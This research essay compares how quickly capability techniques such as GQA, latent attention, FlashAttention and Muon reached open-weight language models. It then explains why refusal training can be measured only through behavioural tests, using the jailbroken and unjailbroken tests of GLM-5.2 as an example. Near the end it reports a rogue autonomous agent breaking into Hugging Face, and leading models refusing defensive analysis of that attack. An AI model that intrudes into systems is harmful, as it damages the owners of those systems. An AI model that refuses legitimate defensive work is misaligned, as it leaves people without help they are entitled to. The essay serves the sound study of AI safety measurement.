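Google's open-weight T5 models normalise by rescaling without subtracting an average, which is effectively RMSNorm. Google's paper on T5 appeared about a week after the RMSNorm preprint, so the T5 team almost certainly didn't learn the method from it. As with GQA and Falcon-40B, the near-zero lag reflects two groups having the same idea. The 40-month figure is also a poor estimate of how long the idea took to spread, because T5 was well known throughout that time.

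SwiGLU's lag is harder to explain away. Touvron and colleagues credit PaLM, a closed Google model, as the inspiration for using it. SwiGLU's inventor, Noam Shazeer, was at Google when he published it, so even PaLM's 26-month lag was within one company. Meta also could have used SwiGLU sooner, in two earlier model families. *Small Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of small open-weight models, lists ReLU, a much older activation function, for OPT and GELU for Galactica. SwiGLU was 27 months old when OPT came out in May 2022 and 33 months old when Galactica did in November 2022.

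One capability technique took about three years to reach Meta's open-weight models, even though it was easy to adopt and its inventor had described it in a short public paper. The hypothesis predicts that kind of delay for safety techniques. The delay rules out a simple version of the hypothesis, in which capability techniques always arrive within months. A weaker version could still hold, because RoPE reached GPT-J quickly and GQA reached Llama 2 in 57 days.

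### Barnett's catalogue

Most of the dates in the table come from Barnett's catalogue of 36 pretraining techniques, which he built to study how much computing power researchers need to develop new methods and whether legal limits on computing would slow that work. He chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the strongest open models when they came out and their developers had described their training in detail. He also went through the reports on the earlier models LLaMA, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2.

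A technique qualified only if at least one of the five models used it, though a paper also counted if a developer cited it as the inspiration for a change. Barnett then estimated how much computing power went into the experiments in the paper that introduced each technique. Only eight of the 36 techniques are architectural. Nine are ways of spreading training over many processors, and the others concern data, efficiency, the training process and the choice of model size. Most of these don't appear in a configuration file.

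Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite work from their own organisations, which inflates the number of techniques attributed to them. He says the catalogue may therefore overstate the share of techniques from China. The same habit would make lags look shorter.

Relying on developers' reports can also miss techniques that have become standard. Barnett's table lists RMSNorm and SwiGLU for Llama 3 but not for DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek-V3 uses both and its configuration file has `rms_norm_eps` and a `silu` activation. By late 2024 the two techniques were probably so common that the developers saw no need to cite them. Configuration files still show techniques that developers no longer cite.

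Much of the apparent speed-up in adoption follows from the catalogue's choice of models. RMSNorm, SwiGLU and RoPE, which date from 2019 to 2021, took years to reach the Llama series, while GQA and the slower rotary settings, both from 2023, took months. But LLaMA was the first model in its series, so a technique from 2019 couldn't have a lag of less than three years. By the same calculation, the transformer itself took 68 months, although Meta's earlier OPT models were already transformers. A technique from 2024 could enter the catalogue only if its lag was short.

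The catalogue also includes only architectural techniques that spread, so it can't show what share of capability techniques developers eventually adopt. Comparing its lags with those of a safety group that includes techniques no developer has adopted yet would mean comparing only successful capability techniques with a mix of successful and unsuccessful safety techniques.

### How grouped-query attention spread after Llama 2

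Lu and colleagues come closer to measuring general practice. They covered open-weight transformer models that generate text one token at a time and have between 100 million and 5 billion parameters. They used base models where those existed and meant to exclude models fine-tuned from others, but their table includes a few fine-tuned models, such as Bloomz. For each model, the table lists the attention type, number of heads, activation function and other settings.

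The survey's abstract gives the number of models as 70, but its introduction gives 57. The table includes a model from November 2024, while one conclusion describes the position as of August, so the researchers may have added models without updating every number. The text also wrongly describes GQA as heads sharing queries, rather than keys and values, but the labels in the table generally follow the usual meaning.

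The table gives roughly these counts, with all the sizes released under one name counted once:

| Year of release | Ordinary attention | GQA | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | at least 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | at least 6 | at least 9, and 2 more in some sizes only | 3 |

The two 2023 models with GQA, TinyLlama and MobileLLaMA, came out in December, seven months after the preprint. GQA became the most common choice in 2024, and Lu and colleagues describe ordinary attention as gradually disappearing. Microsoft still used ordinary attention in Phi-3-mini that April, as did Toyota's research institute in August. Hugging Face used GQA in the two smaller SmolLM models and ordinary attention in the largest, the reverse of Meta's choice for Llama 2.

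The survey also allows a rough estimate of how long techniques took to become typical. Lu and colleagues write that by August 2024 a typical small model had GQA, RMSNorm and a feed-forward layer with a third, gating matrix and the SiLU function (SwiGLU). GQA was then 15 months old, SwiGLU 54 months and RMSNorm 58. Each may have become typical somewhat earlier, so these ages are upper limits. Even so, GQA spread much faster than the other two, perhaps because its smaller cache saves money on every answer the model generates.

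Lu and colleagues add that developers mostly chose these settings by experience, without strict public tests showing that they were better. If so, some developers adopted them by imitating successful models. A developer who copied Llama's design got RMSNorm, SwiGLU and RoPE together and may never have considered them separately. The number of adopters is therefore a poor measure of how many developers evaluated each component.

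Raschka's gallery extends the record to 2026 and includes much larger models. Raschka explains in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* that the collection began with diagrams from his own articles and that most entries link to the model's public configuration file. He leaves an estimate blank when the file lacks the necessary details. The gallery grew from 93 entries in an earlier version to 138 by late November 2026.

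Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists 96 of the 138 entries as using GQA or a close relative. Another 36 use latent attention, two use some other design, and only four use ordinary attention as their main mechanism. One of those four is GPT-2 XL, from 2019, so only three are modern models.

These shares are only a rough guide to open-weight models in general. Raschka picks models that interest him, and he counts entries instead of model families. Qwen3 accounts for at least six of the 96 entries, one for each size. Nous Research's Arete 27B is a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model, so it inherited that model's attention layers. Raschka also groups multi-query attention with GQA. None of this could plausibly reverse the result, because ordinary attention would still be rare even without half the GQA entries.

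### Latent and sparse attention, 2024 to 2026

Latent attention is a useful test because the techniques in LLaMA and Llama 2 are already known to have succeeded. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its DeepSeek-V2 model, and Barnett dates it to 7 May 2024. GQA stores fewer keys and values, while MLA compresses the information for all the heads into one short vector, stores that, and expands it when needed. A separate small key carries the rotary position signal.

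Compressing the cache saves a lot of memory. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which uses DeepSeek's settings, stores 512 compressed numbers and 64 for position per token in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per number, that is 68.6 KiB per token, which matches Raschka's figure. The model has a trillion parameters, but its cache is little more than a quarter the size of Granite's.

DeepSeek's own lag was zero, but other developers took between four months and more than two years.

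| Model with MLA | Developer | Release | Lag from 7 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3 | OpenBMB | September 2024 | about 4 months |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 14 months |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | December 2025 | about 19 months |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 11 February 2026 | 21 months |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | 3 March 2026 | 22 months |
| Hy4-preview | Tencent | 28 August 2026 | nearly 28 months |

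MLA's lag of about four months to its first outside adopter fits the hypothesis well, but its lag to general use does not. Thirty months after publication, MLA was in 36 of the 138 entries (26%) in Raschka's gallery. If adoption means reaching half of new releases, MLA's lag is probably still censored, meaning that it is longer than the thirty months observed so far. The gallery is an imperfect measure of new releases because it includes older models.

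Lack of evidence doesn't explain MLA's slow spread very well. Barnett estimates that DeepSeek's experiments with MLA took about 1,600 times as much computation as those in the RoPE paper, so other developers could see MLA working in a large model from the start. Some may have had less to gain from it. Sarvam released two models on the same day, using MLA in the larger one and keeping GQA in the 30-billion-parameter one. MiniMax also kept GQA in its 230-billion-parameter M2.5, from February 2026, a decision Raschka describes as choosing a classic design over newer ideas.

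DeepSeek's next change to attention spread faster. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small indexer quickly scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention layer then attends only to the highest-scoring ones, typically 2,048. DeepSeek released it in an experimental version of V3.2 in September 2025. Z.ai adopted it in GLM-5 less than five months later, along with MLA, and Tencent followed in August 2026. Naive, Mistral, Moonshot and Baidu released models with it between late September and early November. By late November, 14 of Raschka's entries used it, and only one of those was from DeepSeek.

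Part of the reason may be that developers can add sparse attention to a finished model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with 24 layers of MLA on 27 July 2026. It then converted those layers to sparse attention during post-training and released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 100 days later. Naive similarly replaced the attention layers that cover the whole text in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. Developers can make this kind of architectural change at the same stage as refusal training, without waiting for their next pretraining run.

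## What code and technical reports show about FlashAttention and training methods

A configuration file doesn't record how the developer trained a model, because nobody needs that information to run it. Some capability techniques affect only training or calculation speed, so an outsider has to look for them in published code and in what developers write about their models. FlashAttention is the clearest case, because it computes the same thing as the code it replaces.

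### Attention in blocks

Ordinary attention code stores query-key scores in a table with a row and a column for every token. At 65,536 tokens, the table for a single head has about 4.3 billion entries and takes 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's A100, a common training GPU in 2022, has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory. Each of its 108 processing units also has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory, which is about ten times as fast as main memory.

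The code then turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, an operation called softmax. For a query with scores s₁ to s_N and values v₁ to v_N, the output is

(e^s₁ v₁ + … + e^s_N v_N) / (e^s₁ + … + e^s_N).

The bottom line includes every score in the row, so the code seems to need the whole row before it can work out a single weight. FlashAttention gets around this by keeping three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far, m, the sum ℓ of all the terms e^(s − m), and the sum a of the same terms multiplied by their values. Subtracting m stops the exponentials from growing too large to store. The calculation goes as follows:

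1. Load a block of keys and values into the fast memory, along with a block of queries.
2. Compute the scores for that block and update the largest score from m to m′.
3. Multiply the old ℓ and a by e^(m − m′), so that they match the new largest score.
4. Add the block's own terms to ℓ and a, throw the scores away and move on to the next block.
5. After the last block, divide a by ℓ.

The 2022 version divides after every block and corrects the result at the next one, which comes to the same thing.

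For scores of 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 0, the exponentials are roughly 1, 2, 4 and 1. If the values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, ordinary attention gives (10 + 40 + 120 + 40) ÷ 8 = 26.25. With blocks of two, the first block gives a total weight of ℓ = 1.5 and a weighted sum of values of a = 25. The second block contains a larger score, so the code halves both totals, to 0.75 and 12.5, then adds the new terms to get ℓ = 2 and a = 52.5. The output is 52.5 ÷ 2 = 26.25, the same as with ordinary attention.

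Training also involves a backward pass, which works out how changing each weight would affect the error. Ordinary code reads the stored table again during this pass. FlashAttention keeps only m and ℓ for each query and recomputes the scores, so it does more arithmetic. In Dao and colleagues' GPT-2 test, the count rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations.

### Why the weights don't show it

Dao and colleagues proved that their method returns the same output as ordinary attention, and their training results were consistent with this. They trained a small GPT-2 model with FlashAttention and with two ordinary implementations, from Hugging Face and from Nvidia's Megatron-LM library. All three reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.2, which took 2.7 days with FlashAttention, 9.5 with Hugging Face and 4.7 with Megatron-LM. With a larger GPT-2, perplexity was 14.3 for FlashAttention,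 14.2 for Hugging Face and 14.3 for Megatron-LM, so the FlashAttention model differed from the ordinary ones by no more than they differed from each other.

The weights of such models won't be identical. Computers round the result of each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. These small differences can grow over thousands of training steps. But using a different number of GPUs can have the same effect. To compare the weights, an outsider would need a second copy of the model from an otherwise identical run, and even then couldn't tell which difference in the software was responsible.

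Rounding matters more when a developer trains with low-precision numbers to save time. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) analyses rounding-related failures in training with FlashAttention. These failures are a reason to treat "the same up to rounding" with some care, but they don't help outsiders much, since developers don't usually release models from failed runs.

A long maximum text length in the configuration file is a better clue. Using FlashAttention, Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on texts of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, less time than training on 1,024-token texts took with Megatron-LM. A developer who trains on very long texts almost certainly uses some memory-saving form of attention, though not necessarily FlashAttention.

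### From the preprint to released models

Dao and colleagues posted the FlashAttention preprint on 27 May 2022 and published the code with it. Training BERT-large, an older language model, on eight GPUs took 17.4 minutes with FlashAttention and 20.0 minutes with the Nvidia implementation that held the record in MLPerf, an industry speed benchmark. By November, Nvidia was using ideas from FlashAttention in its own MLPerf entry, according to *FlashAttention adoption*, a list kept by the method's developers.

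BioMedLM, a 2.7-billion-parameter model of biomedical text, is probably the earliest open-weight language model with a clear statement that it used FlashAttention. Stanford CRFM (2022), a university research centre, and the company MosaicML released it on 15 December 2022, 202 days after the FlashAttention preprint. The team wrote that FlashAttention nearly halved the training time and made it possible for them to train a model of that size. BioMedLM has the standard GPT-2 architecture, so readers cannot tell from its design that it used FlashAttention.

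BioMedLM is doubtful evidence of adoption by outsiders. Stanford CRFM presented FlashAttention as one of its own technical advances in its *Year in Review 2022* (2023), where it also claimed that Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon had deployed the method. MosaicML was a separate company, but the centre had an interest in FlashAttention's success.

Meta's first LLaMA models, released the same month as that review, support part of the claim. Touvron and colleagues used an attention implementation from Meta's xformers library. They wrote that it was inspired by a 2021 paper by Rabe and Staats and used the backward pass from FlashAttention, by Dao and colleagues. LLaMA's use of this code can therefore be counted as adopting half of FlashAttention about nine months after its preprint, or as adopting a closely related method more than a year after Rabe and Staats's paper. A yes-or-no entry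 in a dataset would omit this detail, which Meta reported unusually precisely.

MosaicML released MPT-7B on 5 May 2023. Its model card, *MPT-7B*, lists FlashAttention among the changes to a standard transformer. In the released configuration file, the `attn_impl` setting selects ordinary PyTorch attention, but users can change it to `triton` to run the same weights with FlashAttention, which is faster. The setting controls how people run the model, so it doesn't show how MosaicML trained it.

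Falcon-40B followed on 25 May, and the Technology Innovation Institute also listed FlashAttention among the model's features. The model came out almost a year after the FlashAttention preprint, but if the institute used the method from the start of training in December 2022, it adopted it within about seven months.

| Event | Date | Lag from 27 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| BioMedLM | 15 December 2022 | 202 days |
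| LLaMA, with the backward pass only | February 2023 | about 9 months |
| PyTorch 2.0, with automatic selection | March 2023 | nearly 10 months |
| MPT-7B | 5 May 2023 | 343 days |
| Falcon-40B | 25 May 2023 | 363 days |
| Default in Transformers for supported designs | December 2023 | about 18 months |

These lags fit the hypothesis only loosely. GQA reached Llama 2 in 57 days, while FlashAttention took more than six months to reach even BioMedLM, a model from its inventors' own university. Developers also had less reason to delay adopting FlashAttention, because they can switch to it without redesigning the network. Training BioMedLM took about 6.25 days, a small part of that lag.

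### Libraries as a channel of adoption

Most developers use a software library for attention instead of writing their own code. When the library's maintainers adopt a technique, it becomes available to everyone who uses the library.

Libraries adopted FlashAttention early. *FlashAttention adoption* lists what it describes as adoptions within six months of release, including core PyTorch, Megatron-LM, Microsoft's DeepSpeed, MosaicML's Composer and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX. It describes the work for Hugging Face Transformers as still "on-going". Some entries are slightly later, such as BioMedLM, which is listed under its earlier name, PubMedGPT, and came out more than six months after the preprint.

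PyTorch 2.0, released in March 2023, added a general attention function that chooses among several implementations, including FlashAttention, depending on the hardware and data. In December 2023, the Transformers library began to use that function by default for the model designs that supported it. After that, people could run FlashAttention without having heard of it, while the same code on an unsuitable GPU would run ordinary attention. A library default therefore shows that a technique was available, but not how many people used it.

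Libraries can also add some newer techniques to models that have already been released. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, three years before FlashAttention existed, but people can now run it with FlashAttention. For such techniques, it makes more sense to ask which software uses them than which models have them.

Library maintainers can switch FlashAttention on by default because it changes time and memory use but leaves users' results practically the same. Barnett notes that developers can also validate mathematically equivalent implementations like this one without large training runs. A safety technique has to change some of a model's answers to be useful, so a maintainer who switched one on by default would be deciding for users, some of whom would object. This difference would slow the adoption of safety techniques even if developers cared about them as much as capability techniques.

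Each new version still requires some technical work. Dao and colleagues warned in 2022 that every new variant of attention needed its own low-level GPU code, which might not carry over to other GPU designs. FlashAttention-2 came out on 17 July 2023. Stanford CRFM's announcement, *FlashAttention-2* (2023), reported that the original reached only 25–40% of the GPU's theoretical maximum speed. *FlashAttention-3* followed in 2024 and ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as earlier versions. PyTorch offers the newest version, FlashAttention-4, as an option in FlexAttention, which lets a user describe a new variant of attention in a few lines of Python. Users had to select FlashAttention-4 themselves and install a nightly (test) build of PyTorch, so this shows only that it was available to early adopters.

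Other techniques may have helped FlashAttention spread. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, points out that GQA adds to FlashAttention's savings by leaving fewer keys and values to move between levels of memory. A developer already using GQA could gain more by adding FlashAttention.

### Muon, a new way to update the weights

An optimiser is the rule that turns the result of each training step into changes to the weights. AdamW has long been the usual choice, and Meta used it for LLaMA. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, which take a lot of memory.

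Muon updates a whole matrix of weights at a time. It keeps a running average, M, of recent gradients, which indicate how to change the weights to reduce the error. M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of each one. A few strengths are often much larger than the rest and would dominate the update. Muon therefore replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes all the strengths about equal to 1.

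Finding U and V exactly would be slow on a GPU, so Muon approximates the answer with repeated matrix multiplications, a method called Newton–Schulz iteration. The simplest version replaces M with 1.5M − 0.5MMᵀM, which turns each strength s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. Over three steps, a strength of 0.5 rises to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, while a strength of 0.1 reaches only 0.33. Muon uses a faster formula, but its accuracy still depends on the starting strengths. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracked these strengths during training in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

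Unlike FlashAttention, Muon produces different weights from the method it replaces, and a specialist might find a statistical trace of it. But the configuration file has no entry for the optimiser, and no accepted test can identify Muon from the weights of a single model, so the evidence again comes from developers' reports.

Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon as code in late 2024, followed by a blog post in December. Moonshot AI used it to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter open-weight model released in February 2025. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights, and adjusted the size of the updates for different parameters. Meta had similarly modified the published reward formula for Llama 2-Chat.

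Not everyone expected Muon to work at larger scales. *Dion* (April 2025) estimated that in a training run like that of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, Muon's calculations for the feed-forward layers alone would take about 24 seconds per step with existing software. Over roughly a million steps, that would add up to some nine months. Jordan and colleagues had estimated the extra computation at 0.5%, but they assumed that no two GPUs repeated the same work.

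Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. It released the model three months after *Dion* and within a year of Muon's publication. This doesn't refute the estimate, because Kimi K2 divides its feed-forward layers into many small parts, which take less computation for Muon to process than Llama 3's large matrices.

| Model trained with Muon | Developer | Date | Lag from December 2024 |
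|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | Moonshot AI | February 2025 | about 2 months |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | about 7 months |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | about 14 months |
| Tucano 2 | Tucano team | March 2026 (report) | about 15 months |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | by June 2026 | at most 18 months |

The dates are for these models, and their developers may have used Muon earlier. Counting from the first code instead of the blog post would add about two months to each lag. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, which cites the developers' own reports, is the source for Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

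*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), the report on a family of open Portuguese-language models, gives the clearest account of a decision to adopt a method. The team had read about the Muon optimizer's use in large models, which it called "anecdotal evidence", and about some early tests. It then trained two small versions on about 25 billion tokens, one with AdamW alone and one with Muon for the attention and feed-forward weights. Volatility in the size of the gradients was 0.191 with AdamW alone and 0.077 with the combination, which the team chose for its full run. The test took little compute, and the team could use Muon for some weights and keep AdamW for the rest.

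Steadier gradients early in training don't guarantee a better final model. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) found that Muon usually makes rapid progress at first and slows down later. By then, developers had already trained some of the strongest open-weight models with Muon, so they adopted at least this capability technique before researchers had settled when it works best.

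Lion, another alternative to AdamW, reached its first well-known open-weight model sooner after publication than RoPE or FlashAttention reached LLaMA, but it didn't become the usual choice. Its inventors posted their preprint in February 2023, and MosaicML used it for MPT-7B less than three months later. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* credits Lion with steadier updates and with halving the optimiser's memory needs. *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* still described AdamW as the de facto standard in September 2025. It is unclear whether Muon will become the usual choice. It had begun to replace AdamW by June 2026, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, but nobody seems to have counted its share of new releases.

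### How much a developer's statement is worth

When a developer writes that it used FlashAttention or Muon, it is probably telling the truth. The claim is specific, other engineers can compare the reported training speed with their own, and the developer would gain very little from a false claim. MosaicML also published its training code. But a program may support several optimisers and attention methods, so readers also need the settings for the actual run to tell which ones the developer used.

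Technical reports are less reliable as a record of everything developers tried. A team that tests Muon on a small model and goes back to AdamW may never mention the test, while a team that keeps Muon has a result to describe. Later papers on Muon cite the successful cases. These reports and papers can date some adoptions fairly well, but they are little help in estimating what share of developers considered the technique and rejected it.

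A technique's absence from a report is particularly hard to interpret once the technique has become a library default. In 2022, developers had to change their code to use FlashAttention, so they had a good reason to mention it. A developer in 2026 may get it automatically and see no need to mention it, just as DeepSeek apparently saw no need to cite RMSNorm and SwiGLU. The share of reports that mention FlashAttention could therefore fall while its use rises. As a result, reports alone can't show when FlashAttention reached half of new open-weight models, though it almost certainly has.

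## Why safety training cannot be read from model files, and what tests of behaviour recover

Like FlashAttention, refusal training leaves no trace in a model's configuration file. But refusal training changes what the model writes, so outsiders can look for it by sending harmful requests and reading the answers. These tests provide good evidence that a model refuses, but much weaker evidence of how it learned to refuse.

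### Same network, different numbers

In its simplest form, training changes each weight w by a small step,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the error on the current examples and η sets the size of the step. In refusal training, some of the examples pair a harmful request with an answer that declines it, so the error falls as declining becomes more likely. Each step replaces one number with another in the same place. It doesn't add a layer or an attention head, and those are the kinds of things a configuration file lists.

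Suppose a model can begin its answer only with "Sure" or "Sorry", and its last layer computes the score for "Sorry" as a weighted sum of two signals. The first signal is 3 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and the second is always 1. With weights of 0.1 and 0.2, "Sorry" scores 0.5 after a harmful request and 0.2 after a harmless one. If "Sure" always scores 2, the model begins with "Sorry" 18% of the time after a harmful request and 14% after a harmless one. Training then raises the first weight from 0.1 to 1.1. "Sorry" now scores 3.5 after a harmful request, which raises its probability to 82%, while the probability after a harmless request stays at 14%. The layer still has two weights, and only the value of one has changed. In a real model the change is spread over a great many unlabelled weights.

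The dimensions in the configuration files for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 don't show that the chat version had safety training and the base version didn't. Both files give 32 layers, a width of 4,096, an inner width of 11,008 in the feed-forward layers, 32 query heads, 32 key-value heads and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Both versions have about 6.7 billion parameters, and the same code loads either. Any differences between the files are in record-keeping entries, such as the version of the Transformers library that wrote them.

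Other pairs differ a little more. The file for the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B specifies a different token for stopping, because a chat model has to stop at the end of its turn. Some developers add tokens to the vocabulary to mark who is speaking. Others fine-tune by training small extra matrices, called adapters, and an adapter released separately has its own configuration file. These are all signs of further training, but they don't show whether that training included refusals.

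Post-training for capability is just as hard to see in model files. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 without changing its architecture, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the new model had practised cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai considered it capable enough to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. The model's network dimensions would not reveal this training. Grouped-query attention is a capability technique that changes the architecture, while refusal training is a safety technique applied in post-training. When a study compares the two, some of the difference in the evidence therefore comes from the stage of training rather than from whether the technique is meant for safety.

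### Traces elsewhere in a release

Most chat models come with a chat template, a short piece of code that joins a conversation's messages into one text and marks where each turn begins and ends. A template is weak evidence even that the developer intended the model for conversation, because Alibaba also ships one with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

A template may also insert a default system prompt, an instruction that the model reads before the user's first message. If the prompt tells the model to avoid harmful answers, the developer evidently wanted some safety behaviour, but the prompt is separate from the weights. Llama 2-Chat originally had a long default prompt about being safe and respectful. In August 2023 Meta recommended leaving it out because it made the models refuse too many harmless requests. Removing it changed how often Llama 2-Chat refused, even though the model had no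 further training. Researchers who test refusals therefore have to report which system prompt they used.

Model cards can describe safety training directly, but developers choose what to include. Casper and colleagues found it hard to compare data-filtering efforts because the cards often leave out how much data the developer removed or how much computing power it used to remove it. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai didn't disclose its specific training data and methods for GLM-5.2. Z.ai also published no results on the model's safeguards, but the model refuses most openly malicious cyber requests in tests, so it probably had refusal training.

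When a developer publishes both the base and the chat weights, anyone can subtract one set from the other. Differences too large to be rounding errors prove that the two models had different training, and their sizes show which layers changed most. But post-training usually teaches a model to follow instructions, write code and adopt a certain tone as well as to refuse, and subtraction gives only the sum of these changes. To isolate the changes that teach refusal, a researcher would need two chat models trained identically except for the safety examples, and developers rarely release such a pair.

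Researchers have also found, in many open-weight chat models, a direction in the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) that is associated with refusing. Its presence confirms that the model has learned to refuse, which a few dozen prompts would show more easily, but it doesn't identify the training method.

### How a refusal test works

A basic refusal test needs a set of harmful prompts, a set of benign prompts that look harmful, and a grader that decides whether each answer is a refusal. The tester sends every prompt to the model, then calculates what share of the harmful prompts and what share of the benign prompts the model refused.

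The benign set matters because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful one. If one model refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 60% of benign ones, and another refuses 80% and 5%, the first scores higher on harmful prompts, but the second is much better at distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones. Its two refusal rates differ by 75 percentage points, compared with 35 for the first model.

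Good benign prompts share vocabulary with the harmful ones. For example, a question about how a vaccine weakens a virus uses many of the same words as a question about making a virus more dangerous. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biology questions, uses several levels from benign to high-risk, on the grounds that most earlier benchmarks didn't separate catastrophic risks from research with both good and bad uses. A tester can then see roughly at which level a model starts to refuse.

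Grading is harder than it sounds. A simple program can search for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but it would count an answer that began that way and then gave full instructions. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model can refuse without using a stock phrase. Most testers now use a second language model as the grader, and it makes mistakes too. If it recognises a share s of real refusals and wrongly counts a share f of other answers, a model with a true refusal rate r will appear to have a rate of

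rs + (1 − r)f.

If a grader flags 90% of the responses that show a behaviour (s) and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't (f), a true rate of 95% is measured as 86%, and a true rate of 5% is measured as 14%. Two studies with different graders can therefore report rates ten points apart for the same model.

Testers also have to choose what kinds of request to send. A single message is the easiest to test. They can also spread a harmful request over several messages, wrap it in a jailbreak (wording designed to get around refusals), or give the model tools and ask it to carry out a long task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on Reflection's open-weight model, describes an in-house test suite that combines all four kinds across 15 categories of harm. The suite measures how well a model follows Reflection's own policies, so a high score would partly show that the company's training and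 its test agree.

Figures labelled "refusal rate" can differ greatly depending on the requests used in the test. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and several other models. The models did well on standard safety benchmarks, but their worst-case safety rates fell below 6% under adversarial prompts.

### GLM-5.2, tested twice

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and two groups soon tested whether it would help with cyberattacks. One group found that it refused most requests, and the other found that it refused none.

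The more detailed account is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, so no filter on Z.ai's service could have blocked a request. The test is therefore better evidence about the model itself, although CAISI also used the system prompt that Z.ai recommends.

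CAISI's first cyber test had 30 requests, each a single message with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. They covered tasks such as planning attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and evading defences. CAISI sent each request first on its own and then with a jailbreak, using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. A grading model judged whether each answer fully complied. CAISI also measured how many of the relevant details the answer contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write nothing useful.

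GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests with or without the jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed, not more.

In its second test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to a limit of 300, before the model or its safeguards stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with offensive cyber tasks when the request isn't openly malicious.

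The other group, the nonprofit SaferAI, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which cites a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI also found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web compares the models' refusals only on cyber tasks, so GLM-5.2's lack of refusals on biology tasks isn't evidence that closed models would have refused more of them.

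SaferAI's result agrees with CAISI's second test, though it appears to contradict the first. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse openly malicious requests but not technical work that could be part of an attack. "Refused none" is therefore poor evidence that the model had no refusal training, and would be better evidence that whatever training it had didn't cover such tasks.

The tests also use few tasks. If a model refused 27 of 30 requests, its true refusal rate on similar requests could plausibly be from about 74% to 97%. If it refused none of ten tasks, its true rate could still be as high as 26%. These ranges are calculated as if the tasks were a random sample, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

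In the second group of tests, CAISI tested the closed American models as the public gets them, including any classifiers that their developers run alongside them, but tested GLM-5.2 using only its weights. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models it tested. This is a fair comparison of what users can get, but a much less fair one of refusal training, because some of the American refusals may have come from a classifier.

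It is open to argument whether GLM-5.2 should have refused the exploit tasks. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face wanted a model to analyse data from the attack. Leading American models declined because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. A benchmark could easily include similar requests in its harmful set and count the American models' refusals as successes, even though Hugging Face would have counted them as failures.

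### A comparison across developers

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores nine developers on several safety tests, and five of the nine are known for open-weight models. Two of the tests concern requests for help with weapons. HarmBench uses direct requests for chemical or biological harm, and a model fails if it explains how to do the task, even with a warning attached. SOSBench uses requests for help specific enough to be of practical use, and also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Higher scores indicate safer behaviour.

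| Developer | HarmBench score | SOSBench grade | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 95.3 | D | 62.8 |
| Alibaba | 85.7 | D− | 53.6 |
| Meta | 59.4 | F+ | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek | 50.5 | F | 29.2 |
| Mistral | 18.8 | F− | 9.4 |

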